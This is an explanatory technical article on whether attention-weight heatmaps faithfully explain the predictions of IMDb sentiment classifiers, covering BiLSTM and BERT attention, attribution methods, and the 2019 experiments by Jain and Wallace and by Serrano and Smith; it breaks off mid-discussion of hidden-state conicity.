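# What attention weights can and cannot reveal about sentiment classifiers trained on IMDb reviews

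## IMDb reviews, encoder classifiers and attention weights

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) have been a standard test of it since 2011. Many of the programs that researchers test on these reviews are encoder classifiers. These are neural networks that turn every token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and then predict a label from those vectors. Many of them compute attention weights in the process. Each is a non-negative number that gives one position's share in a weighted average of vectors, and the weights in one average sum to 1.

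A program can easily shade each word of a review by its attention weight, and the resulting heatmap looks like an explanation of the review's label. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows one for a review that calls a film a waste of time. The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the word that stands out in the heatmap is "waste". Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether such weights show which words produced a label.

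The hope behind such displays predates the argument about them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer network, mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

### The dataset and its namesakes

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, built the IMDb Large Movie Review Dataset at Stanford. It holds 50,000 labelled reviews, half positive and half negative, in a training set and a test set of 25,000 each, so blind guessing scores 50%. Another 50,000 reviews come without labels. IMDb users give a film 1 to 10 stars, and Maas and colleagues turned the stars into two labels. A review with 4 stars or fewer counts as negative, one with 7 or more counts as positive, and reviews with 5 or 6 stars stayed out of the labelled sets. The lukewarm cases are therefore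 missing, and Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes what remains as "highly polar". According to the readme file of *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the star rating sits in each review's file name, outside the text. (Some reviewers typed a score into the review anyway, which gives a classifier a shortcut to the label.)

Maas and colleagues criticised the earlier benchmark, a set of 2,000 film reviews that Pang and Lee released in 2004, because many of its reviews covered the same films. Of these reviews, 1,299 shared their film with at least one other, and 249 of the 406 films with more than one review had the same label on all of them. In the published splits, about half of the test reviews had a training review of the same film with the same label, so a classifier could do well by memorising character names. Their own dataset has at most 30 reviews of any film, and no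 film appears in both the training set and the test set.

The dataset's size helped too. With 25,000 test reviews, a gain of 0.1 percentage points means 25 more reviews classified correctly, so small differences between systems are less likely to be noise. The dataset was also free to download, and it is still in regular use. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification with Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion* (2025) calls it a standard benchmark and keeps the original split.

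In 2011, a linear classifier that used only which words occurred in an IMDb review, not their order, reached 87.80% accuracy, and the best system that Maas and colleagues tried reached 88.89%. Most of these reviews can therefore be classified from their vocabulary alone. This makes it reasonable to look for explanations at the level of single words, as heatmaps do, but it does not show which words a given network relied on.

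Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, counted 292 word pieces in the average IMDb review and 3,045 in the longest. Jain and Wallace reported an average of 179 tokens for their preprocessed version and tested on 4,356 reviews instead of the full test set of 25,000. Such differences are common, so results that two papers report "on IMDb" are often not based on the same texts.

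Papers that report results on "IMDB" sometimes use different datasets. In 2014, Diao and colleagues published a corpus of IMDb reviews in which the task is to predict the rating itself, in ten classes, and much work on document classification also calls that corpus "IMDB". *DocBERT* (2019), which uses it, reports that cutting reviews to 256 tokens pushed BERT's accuracy below that of a much smaller recurrent network, and concludes that the task needs the entire document. These findings do not carry over to the two-class reviews, where truncation lowers accuracy very little (see the numbers further down). *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) uses "IMDB" for a Polish machine translation of only the reviews longer than 2,000 characters. From here on, "IMDb" means the two-class English dataset of 2011.

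### A recurrent classifier with one attention layer

The argument over attention began with a fairly simple network, the BiLSTM with attention. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time and updates an internal vector at each step. A BiLSTM runs two LSTMs, one from each end of the text, and joins their vectors at each position $t$ into a hidden state $h_t$ that depends on the words on both sides.

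In the version that Jain and Wallace describe, attention then works in four steps. The network gives each hidden state a score, and a common way to do so is the additive form

$$s_t = v^{\top}\tanh(W h_t + b),$$

where $v$, $W$ and $b$ are learned. (In question answering the score also depends on the question. A film review has no question attached, so that term drops out.) The softmax function turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

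$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The network averages the hidden states with these weights, $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. It then multiplies the average by a learned vector $\theta$ to get the logit, the raw score that the sigmoid function converts into a probability. The network predicts a positive label when the logit is positive.

Because the last step is linear, the logit splits up neatly by position:

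$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t).$$

Each position contributes its attention weight times a second number, $\theta \cdot h_t$, which can be positive, negative or close to zero. A heatmap of attention weights shows only the weight. For example, if a text has three tokens with scores 0, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If the second factors are 1, 1 and −4, the logit is about −2.9, the probability of a positive label is about 0.05, and the third token is responsible for the negative label. If the −4 were 0 instead, the heatmap would be identical, but the third token would contribute nothing and the label would become (barely) positive. The formula permits both cases, so finding out which one trained networks resemble takes experiments.

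An attention weight applies to the hidden state at a position, which can contain information from other words. The hidden state at "waste" comes from a network that has processed the whole review, so it may contain information from "what a" or from a much earlier sentence. Jain and Wallace also built a plain encoder in which $h_t$ depends only on token $t$, so a weight on a position in that network is a weight on a word.

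The BiLSTM is a weak classifier by current standards. Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.88 on IMDb, which is roughly how well classifiers based on word lists performed in 2011.

### BERT and the [CLS] vector

BERT is a transformer encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google trained in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). In pretraining, the network learned to fill in hidden words in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, and to tell whether one passage followed another. In fine-tuning, it continues training on labelled examples of a single task, such as classifying IMDb reviews by sentiment, which changes all of its parameters. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 110 million parameters.

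BERT's tokenizer splits a review into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a rare word may become several tokens. It adds a special token, [CLS], at the front and another, [SEP], at the end. Each token's starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token, one for its position and one for the segment it belongs to. Twelve layers then update all of these vectors in turn.

Inside a layer, each attention head projects every position's vector in three ways, giving a query, a key and a value. The query of position $i$ and the key of position $j$ determine how much weight $i$ gives to $j$, and the value of $j$ is the content that the weight applies to. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

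$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in BERT-base. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors can grow large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from. The softmax is applied to each row separately, so row $i$ of the resulting matrix holds the weights that position $i$ uses to average the values of all positions, including its own.

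The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, projects them again and adds the result to each position's existing vector. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a position keeps its earlier content even if every head gives that position a weight near zero. A small feed-forward network with its own residual connection then transforms each position separately before the next layer begins.

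After the last layer, the classifier uses only the final vector at [CLS]. Sun and colleagues write the prediction as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$, where $h$ is that vector and $W$ is a small matrix learned from scratch during fine-tuning. With two labels, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is a single logit. [CLS] has no meaning of its own in the review, but it comes to represent the review because training pushes the network to collect there whatever predicts the label. Devlin and colleagues note that its vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. This is still the textbook design, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the final [CLS] vector lacks.

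Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on IMDb with the classifier attached at different depths. The error rate was 11.07% with features from the first layer, 6.83% with those from the sixth, and 5.42% with those from the last. This suggests that the early layers already provide enough evidence to classify most reviews correctly, and that the later layers add enough to roughly halve the error rate.

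BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, of which [CLS] and [SEP] take two. About one IMDb review in eight (12.69%) is longer than that, and something has to go. Sun and colleagues compared the options:

| What BERT receives | Test error on IMDb |
|---|---|
| First 510 tokens | 5.63% |
| Last 510 tokens | 5.44% |
| First 128 and last 382 tokens | 5.42% |
| Whole review in chunks, chunk vectors averaged | 5.89% |
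| Whole review in chunks, combined by attention | 5.49% |

The best and worst ways of truncating differ by about 50 reviews out of 25,000, and using the whole text in chunks did not help. This may be because reviewers tend to state their verdict more than once. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) compares versions of a model with room for 512 and about 8,000 tokens. The longer window also made little difference there, adding less than one point on average over four existing datasets with long texts, including the Polish "IMDB". Truncation does matter for explanation, though, because a heatmap cannot cover text that the model never received, and a reader who sees the full review on screen may not realise that the middle played no part.

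### One heatmap or 144 matrices

The BiLSTM produces one weight per token for each review, so each review has a single natural heatmap, and a researcher who wants to test "the attention" knows which numbers to test.

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head produces a matrix of attention weights, giving 144 matrices in all. For a review that fills the 512-token window, each matrix is 512 by 512, and together they contain nearly 38 million weights. No single matrix represents the model's attention as a whole, so anyone drawing one heatmap over the words has to choose how to reduce them.

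A popular choice is to average the [CLS] rows of the 12 heads in the last layer, because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector and the other rows of that layer have no effect on the label. But the vectors that this row averages have already been through 11 layers of mixing, so the objection about hidden states in the BiLSTM applies here with more force. The vector at the position of "waste" in layer 12 may contain much information from other words. Averaging the heads also counts them equally, although one head's output may change the logit far more than another's. Other choices are to average over all the layers, or to multiply the matrices layer by layer to trace information back to the input words. Each method gives a different picture of the same prediction. [CLS] and [SEP] also receive attention weight, which most heatmaps leave out.

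Any finding that attention is or is not faithful in BERT therefore depends on a particular way of reducing 144 matrices to a row of numbers. The BiLSTM does not require this reduction, which is one reason findings about one kind of network do not automatically apply to the other.

### Accuracy today, and newer encoders

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three encoders fine-tuned on the IMDb training set with two large language models prompted without examples. The encoders are BERT, RoBERTa, which keeps BERT's architecture but changes its pretraining, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The test set was 12,500 reviews, half of the official one, and the costs are based on January 2026 prices.

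| Model | Accuracy on IMDb | Estimated cost per million reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.74% | $12 |
| BERT | 93.43% | $25 |
| RoBERTa | 94.84% | $33 |
| GPT-4o | 96.11% | $843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.45% | $1,175 |

Other recent results for encoders are similar. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto and Yadav, 2026) reports 93.02% accuracy for RoBERTa, the best of the single models it tested. Sun and colleagues had already reached an error rate of 4.37% in 2019 by pretraining BERT further on the IMDb texts before fine-tuning it. Accuracy has more or less levelled off, and the language models beat RoBERTa by under two points while costing at least 25 times as much. A fine-tuned encoder is still a sensible tool for labelling millions of short texts, so it still matters how to explain one.

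*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for the longest IMDb review. It encodes positions by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding a position vector at the start. The change that matters most for heatmaps is that only every third layer has global attention, in which every token can give weight to every other. In the remaining layers, a token can give weight only to tokens within a sliding window of 128 tokens.

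The base model has 22 layers, and Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation lists a default of 12 heads per layer, which makes 264 matrices instead of 144. In most of them, the [CLS] row is zero for all but the opening of a review. These zeros come from the architecture and don't indicate whether the later words mattered, because those words can still affect [CLS] through other positions and through the global layers. Averaging these matrices with the global ones would make the first sentences of every review look important.

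ModernBERT's software lets users replace the [CLS] vector with the mean of all the final vectors. warner-benjamin (2024), a contributor to that code, argued that the mean could do better on texts of more than 128 tokens, since [CLS] "doesn't see all the output in all the attention layers". When the mean is used, no single row of attention weights in the last layer leads to the label, so the usual method for making a BERT heatmap, which starts from such a row, can't be applied.

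### Faithful and plausible explanations

People can want a heatmap to be plausible or faithful, and much confusion has come from conflating the two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the distinction that most later work uses. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A more workable definition of faithfulness is that the explanation correctly shows what the prediction depended on.

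A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. One that highlights "waste" is plausible because a person would point to the same word, and it would be just as plausible if the classifier had responded to the length of the review. A faithful heatmap for a badly trained classifier might highlight commas and look absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg think the dangerous explanations are those that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction.

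They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who look at a heatmap can only compare it with their own reasons for calling the review negative. They also reject usefulness as a test. In their example, an imaginary system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although every heatmap was unfaithful.

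On this view, a heatmap is a checkable claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that the format assumes that parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fails for phrases such as "not bad at all". Jacovi and Goldberg note that people had called attention "inherently interpretable", and reply that this label is itself a claim that needs testing.

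Finally, they argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some input, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Their example is a method that fails on question answering but is faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

### Attribution methods

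Researchers usually check attention weights against an attribution method, which scores each input token for its influence on the prediction. Five such methods are common. In the formulas, $f$ is the logit, $x$ is the sequence of embedding vectors that enter the network, and $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$.

- Leave-one-out deletes token $t$, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. With two labels, the measure that Jain and Wallace use comes down to the absolute change in the probability of a positive label.
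- The gradient norm, $\lVert \partial f/\partial x_t \rVert$, measures how sensitive the logit is to a tiny change in the token's vector. It has no sign, so it cannot separate words that favour a positive label from words that favour a negative one.
- Gradient times input, $x_t \cdot \partial f/\partial x_t$, multiplies the sensitivity by the vector itself. This estimates, by a straight-line approximation, how much the logit would fall if the vector shrank to zero, and it does have a sign.
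- Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a path. The path leads from a neutral baseline $x'$ (all zeros, say, or padding tokens) to the actual input: $(x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + a(x-x'))}{\partial x_t}\,da$. The scores of all tokens add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more. The coefficient of a word is its score.

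The measure that Jain and Wallace call a gradient is the absolute value of gradient times input, computed for the predicted probability. They differentiate with respect to the one-hot entry that selects a word from the vocabulary, and by the chain rule that derivative equals the word's embedding times the gradient at the embedding. They also hold the attention weights fixed while differentiating, so the measure leaves out any influence a word has by changing those weights.

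None of the five methods provides ground truth about the model. Leave-one-out, for instance, gives a low score to "waste" in a review that also contains "awful", because either word alone is enough to determine the label. If attention disagrees with one of these methods, at least one of the two is wrong about the model, or they measure different things.

Does a high attention weight on a word in the heatmap mean that, without that word, the classifier would have given a different label or been less confident in the same one?

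## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Two papers from 2019 showed that a word in a recurrent classifier can have a high attention weight even though the label hardly depends on it. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, then replaced the weights to see whether the prediction would change. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the vectors with the highest weights and counted how often the label flipped.

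### Two requirements

People who look at a heatmap tend to assume that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace argue that if this were true, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and a different set of weights should give a different prediction. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), an overview of how transformers fail, calls these two requirements consistency and exclusivity.

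Exclusivity matters because different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Suppose that one set of weights highlights "waste", another highlights "was", and the classifier gives the same output with both. The two heatmaps suggest different reasons for the prediction, and the output gives no grounds for preferring either. Jain and Wallace conclude that presenting either one as the explanation is misleading.

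They tested both requirements on ten datasets, which also covered question answering and medical records. For IMDb, they trained the BiLSTM with attention and, for comparison, the plain encoder, which represents each word without its context. Before training, they replaced every word containing a digit with the same placeholder, so that "3/10" and "9/10" looked identical and could not reveal the label.

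### Agreement with gradients and with deletion

To measure agreement, Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens of each review twice, by attention weight and by an importance score, and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Tau compares every pair of tokens. A pair is concordant if the token with more attention also has the higher importance score, and discordant if it has the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $T$ tokens,

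$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{T(T-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose attention ranks the words of "what a waste" in the order "waste", "a", "what", and gradients rank them "waste", "what", "a". Two of the three word pairs are in the same order in both rankings, so $\tau$ is 1/3. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

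These are the averages on IMDb, with the negative class first:

| Attention weights compared with | Mean $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order | Reviews with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, BiLSTM | 0.37 / 0.37 | about 69% | 100% / 99% |
| Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | 0.30 / 0.31 | about 65% | 99% / 98% |
| Gradients, plain encoder | 0.65 / 0.66 | about 83% | 100% / 100% |

Nearly all the correlations are statistically significant, but this says little about their strength. If two rankings have nothing to do with each other, $\tau$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of

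$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2T+5)}{9T(T-1)}}.$$

If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of Kendall's $\tau$ between them is 0.05 for a review of 179 tokens, the IMDb average, so any $\tau$ above about 0.10 passes the usual 5% test. For a sentence of 19 tokens it is 0.17, and $\tau$ has to reach about 0.33. Jain and Wallace's results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews, fit this pattern. The correlations with gradients were slightly stronger there than on IMDb (0.40 and 0.38), yet only 59% and 58% were significant. A significant result is evidence only that $\tau$ is not zero, and in a long review even a weak correlation can be significant.

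The gap between the two encoders is more informative. In the plain encoder, only token $t$ affects the vector $h_t$. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, so the gradient score of token $t$ is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word. Two rankings that share a factor will usually correlate, so part of the 0.65 follows from how the gradient score is computed. In the BiLSTM, changing one word alters the hidden states at many positions, and the word's gradient score sums the effects through the attention weights at all of them. The weight at the word's own position is only one of many that contribute. Jain and Wallace also suspect that the gap arises because the hidden states mix context.

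Jain and Wallace also considered the objection that tau counts all pairs of words equally, though most words in a review are irrelevant to its sentiment. If ten of 179 words matter, 89% of the pairs compare two irrelevant words, and their order may be noise. They reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. But averaged over their datasets, these two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25. Noise also would not explain why attention agreed with leave-one-out so much better in the plain encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

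This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Gradients and leave-one-out both estimate how the output responds to a change in a word, so they might rank even the unimportant words alike. Attention could still pick out the same few top words, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. (Whether agreement with another imperfect measure is a fair test is a separate dispute.) In their other two experiments, Jain and Wallace avoid the problem by changing the weights and looking at the output directly.

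### Shuffling the weights

The second experiment has four steps:

1. Run the BiLSTM on a review and record its hidden states, attention weights and output.
2. Assign the same weights to the positions in a random order, leaving the hidden states as they were.
3. Compute the new output and record how far the probability moved.
4. Repeat this 100 times and take the median change.

If the network had weighted "waste" heavily because the label depended on it, moving that weight to random words should usually change the prediction. In the review that calls a film a waste of time, the median change was 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many such cases across their datasets, including texts in which one word held much of the attention.

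The network's linear last step helps explain this. Let $c_t = \theta\cdot h_t$, the factor that a heatmap leaves out. This is the logit the classifier would produce if position $t$ had all the weight. The actual logit, $\sum_t \alpha_t c_t$, is a weighted average of these position logits. Averaged over all possible shuffles of the weights, the logit equals the unweighted average of the position logits. Shuffling therefore makes little difference when the position logits are close together or when the weighted average is near the unweighted one.

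The changes are also small partly because Jain and Wallace measure them in probability, which moves very little when the classifier is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. A change of 0.006 takes the logit to about −4.1 in one direction or −5.5 in the other, a visible shift on that scale. The figure of 0.006 therefore shows that shuffling came nowhere near flipping the label, but not that the weights had no effect on the score.

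### Searching for adversarial attention

In the third experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\alpha\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\beta\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right),$$

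where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln(p_t/q_t)$. The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical. It reaches its ceiling of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if no token has weight in both.

For each review, the search looks for $k$ alternative sets of weights at once, $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$, and maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big),$$

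where $\hat\alpha$ stands for the network's own weights. The first sum rewards distance from those weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives, so that the search does not return $k$ copies of one solution. Each alternative must keep the predicted probability within 0.01 of the original. In practice, Jain and Wallace turned this limit into a heavy penalty and used a standard gradient-based optimiser. They then kept the largest divergence among the alternatives that respected the limit. The hidden states and the output layer stayed the same throughout.

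For the "waste of time" review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. For a review that calls its film one of the best film noir movies ever made, very different weights changed the output by 0.004. Across the datasets, a large number of texts had alternative weights whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for such alternatives to be harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on one word.

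It is unsurprising that alternative weights exist, because the weights of a 179-token review can vary in 177 dimensions while still summing to 1 and preserving one output. How far they can move is more important. If "waste" were the only position with a strongly negative logit, taking weight away from it would have to raise the probability. A search that reaches the ceiling has put all the weight on other words, so the logit at one or more of their positions must be negative enough to give the same prediction by itself. For the "waste" review, that means a logit below about −3.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.02. The hidden states therefore contained strong evidence for the label at positions that the heatmap did not highlight.

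*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, concludes that attention "is not uniquely identified by the model's output". This claim is narrower than the title of the paper *Attention is not Explanation*. The experiment in that paper changes the attention weights for one review at a time and doesn't show that a trained attention layer would produce such weights. Researchers later ran a more demanding test by training whole networks to hide which words they use.

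### Where attention did better, and what the authors concede

Attention did better on one task, in which the classifier reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts whether the patient has a diagnosis code for diabetes. For summaries that the BiLSTM classified as positive, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found only alternatives that resembled the original weights. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and the predicted probability drops if those words get too little weight. No particular word indicates that a patient does not have diabetes, and for summaries classified as negative, it was again easy to find very different weights.

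Film reviews are probably closer to the negative summaries in this respect, since a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so more than once. But an IMDb review whose verdict depends on a single phrase might resemble the positive summaries, in which case its heatmap would be more trustworthy.

The diabetes results also raise doubts about tau. Attention's rank correlation with gradients was lower for the positive class (0.38) than for the negative class (0.47), even though attention did well on the two interventions in the positive class. The IMDb tau of 0.37 is almost the same as the positive-class figure, so it does not settle on its own whether a heatmap is faithful, and the shuffling and the search are better evidence.

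Jain and Wallace acknowledge several limits of their study. They do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they say that how strongly attention should correlate with these measures is subjective. They tested only a few common forms of attention, mostly on top of recurrent encoders. A prediction may also have several sufficient explanations, and a heatmap that shows only one is incomplete but not wrong. They would prefer an explanation to show all of them, but accept that others may disagree.

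The most important concession is that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Later critics emphasised the difference between weights that a researcher can insert and weights that a model would learn. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) summarise the best-known reply, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, as arguing that the 2019 experiments do not fully refute an explanatory role for attention.

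A follow-up study, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019), gave similar results. For BiLSTMs on five kinds of prediction, it found correlations with gradients between 0.24 and 0.49. In a new test, the study replaced the trained BiLSTM's attention weights with weights computed from the sizes of the coefficients in a simple linear classifier, which has one coefficient per word.

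When predicting whether a patient would return to intensive care, the BiLSTM scored 0.71 with its own attention weights, 0.69 with the replacement weights and 0.63 when trained without attention. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Across all tasks, replacing the weights changed the score by between −0.05 and +0.02. An attention layer can therefore be very useful for accuracy even when quite different weights would do nearly as well, so the case against heatmaps does not imply that attention does nothing.

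### Removing items until the label flips

Serrano and Smith used an easier test of attention weights than Jain and Wallace, who had checked whether the weights reflect the importance of the words that enter the network. Serrano and Smith checked only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. If the weights fail this easier test, they can hardly be a reliable guide to the importance of the words.

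Their "IMDB" is the ten-class corpus of Diao and colleagues, not the two-class dataset. Its reviews average 395 words, and the classifiers were right about half the time or slightly less. A flip can mean that the prediction changes from 8 stars to 9, which should be easier to cause than a change from negative to positive. Flips would therefore probably be rarer in a two-class classifier.

Serrano and Smith trained six kinds of classifier on this corpus. Three apply attention to all the words of a review at once, and the other three build a vector for each sentence and then apply attention to the sentences. In each group, one classifier has a recurrent encoder, which mixes context from the whole sequence into each vector. Another has a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only two neighbours on each side, and the third has no encoder that mixes context.

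Serrano and Smith removed an item by setting its attention weight to zero, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, and rerunning the final classification layer. Without the rescaling, the average vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the output might change for that reason alone. They removed the item with the highest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. The last column of the table gives the results for removing the item with the highest product of attention weight and gradient, a ranking they introduced for comparison.

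| Encoder, and what attention covers | Highest attention weight | Random item | Highest weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, words | 14.6% | 0.2% | 18.5% |
| Convolutional, words | 17.5% | 0.5% | 27.2% |
| None, words | 27.9% | 0.6% | 36.8% |
| Recurrent, sentences | 14.4% | 3.6% | 18.4% |
| Convolutional, sentences | 18.1% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| None, sentences | 41.4% | 9.9% | 52.1% |

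*Share of the ten-class IMDB test reviews whose predicted rating changes when one item is removed.*

Attention is clearly informative in the recurrent word-level classifier, where removing the item with the top weight was about 70 times as likely to change the rating as removing a random one. But in 85% of the reviews, removing the top item did not change the rating. Serrano and Smith found this kind of result surprising, especially for the sentence-level classifiers, which typically distribute attention weight over fairly few sentences. They also found that removing the top item nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more than removing the random item did, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the top item's weight was larger by 0.4.

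The position logits explain how this can happen. If the logit is $z$ and the network loses position $t$, the new logit is

$$z'=\frac{z-\alpha_t c_t}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

With ten classes, the same formula holds for the score of each class. A large attention weight affects the prediction only if the vector it applies to differs from the others. Suppose the top item has half of the attention and a position logit of −3, and the rest also average −3. Removing the item leaves the overall logit at −3.

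### Which ranking flips the label soonest

Reviews are repetitive, so removing one item may not change the prediction. Serrano and Smith instead removed items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so they compared the ranking by attention weight with three others: a random order, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight.

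Ranking by attention often beat the random order but did far worse than the other two rankings. Across all four datasets, Serrano and Smith had 16 classifiers whose encoders mix context. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention to change the label for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts for which gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. When attention covered words, even the better rankings often required removing a large share of a text before the label changed. Serrano and Smith point out that an explanation of hundreds of words would be of little use, even if it were the smallest possible.

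The gradient rankings succeed because they include a factor that a heatmap leaves out. In a classifier with one logit, this factor is $c_t$, the gradient of the logit with respect to $\alpha_t$. Multiplying it by the weight gives $\alpha_t c_t$, the contribution of position $t$ to the logit. Removing the largest contributions first flips a positive label with the fewest removals, because the label flips as soon as the remaining contributions add up to less than zero. Ranking by this product is therefore the best possible ranking for this test on the two-class BiLSTM. With ten classes the result is no longer exact, but the reasoning is similar.

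Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a vector supports or opposes the predicted label. If a vector with a high weight opposes the label, removing it strengthens the prediction. Serrano and Smith concede that their test counts this as a failure of attention. On a looser definition, attention might correctly identify the vectors with the most influence in either direction. That is a weaker claim than most heatmaps suggest, since a viewer who sees "waste" shaded in a negative review will assume that the word favoured the negative label.

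Gradients alone did better than attention weights only when many items had to be removed. In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the item with the highest gradient flipped fewer labels than removing the item with the highest attention weight. For the recurrent word-level classifier on IMDB, the shares flipped were 11.0% and 14.6%, respectively. A vector can strongly favour a label and still contribute almost nothing because its attention weight is tiny.

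### How recurrent encoders spread the signal

Serrano and Smith attribute the late flips to the recurrent encoder, which they say copies the evidence for a label into many hidden states. The word "waste" influences the vectors before and after it, so those vectors still contain its contribution when the network loses the vector at "waste". They took the idea from machine translation, where researchers had noticed that recurrent encoders can shift a word's information to a neighbouring position, so attention appears to point at the wrong word.

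The comparison of encoders supports this. With attention over words, labels flipped much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally gave at least as good a ranking as gradients. Repetition in the reviews can't explain these differences by itself, because all the classifiers processed the same texts.

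However, part of the difference may arise because the classifiers without an encoder made less confident predictions in general. Even random removal usually flipped labels sooner without an encoder than with one, which suggests this. These classifiers were also slightly less accurate, at 45.4% on IMDB for the word-level version against 49.1% for the recurrent one. In most of them, the product ranking still often needed fewer removals than attention, so the mixing of context is not the whole problem.

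More direct evidence comes from the two-class IMDb reviews. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states within a text are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\!\left(h_t,\ \frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}h_j\right).$$

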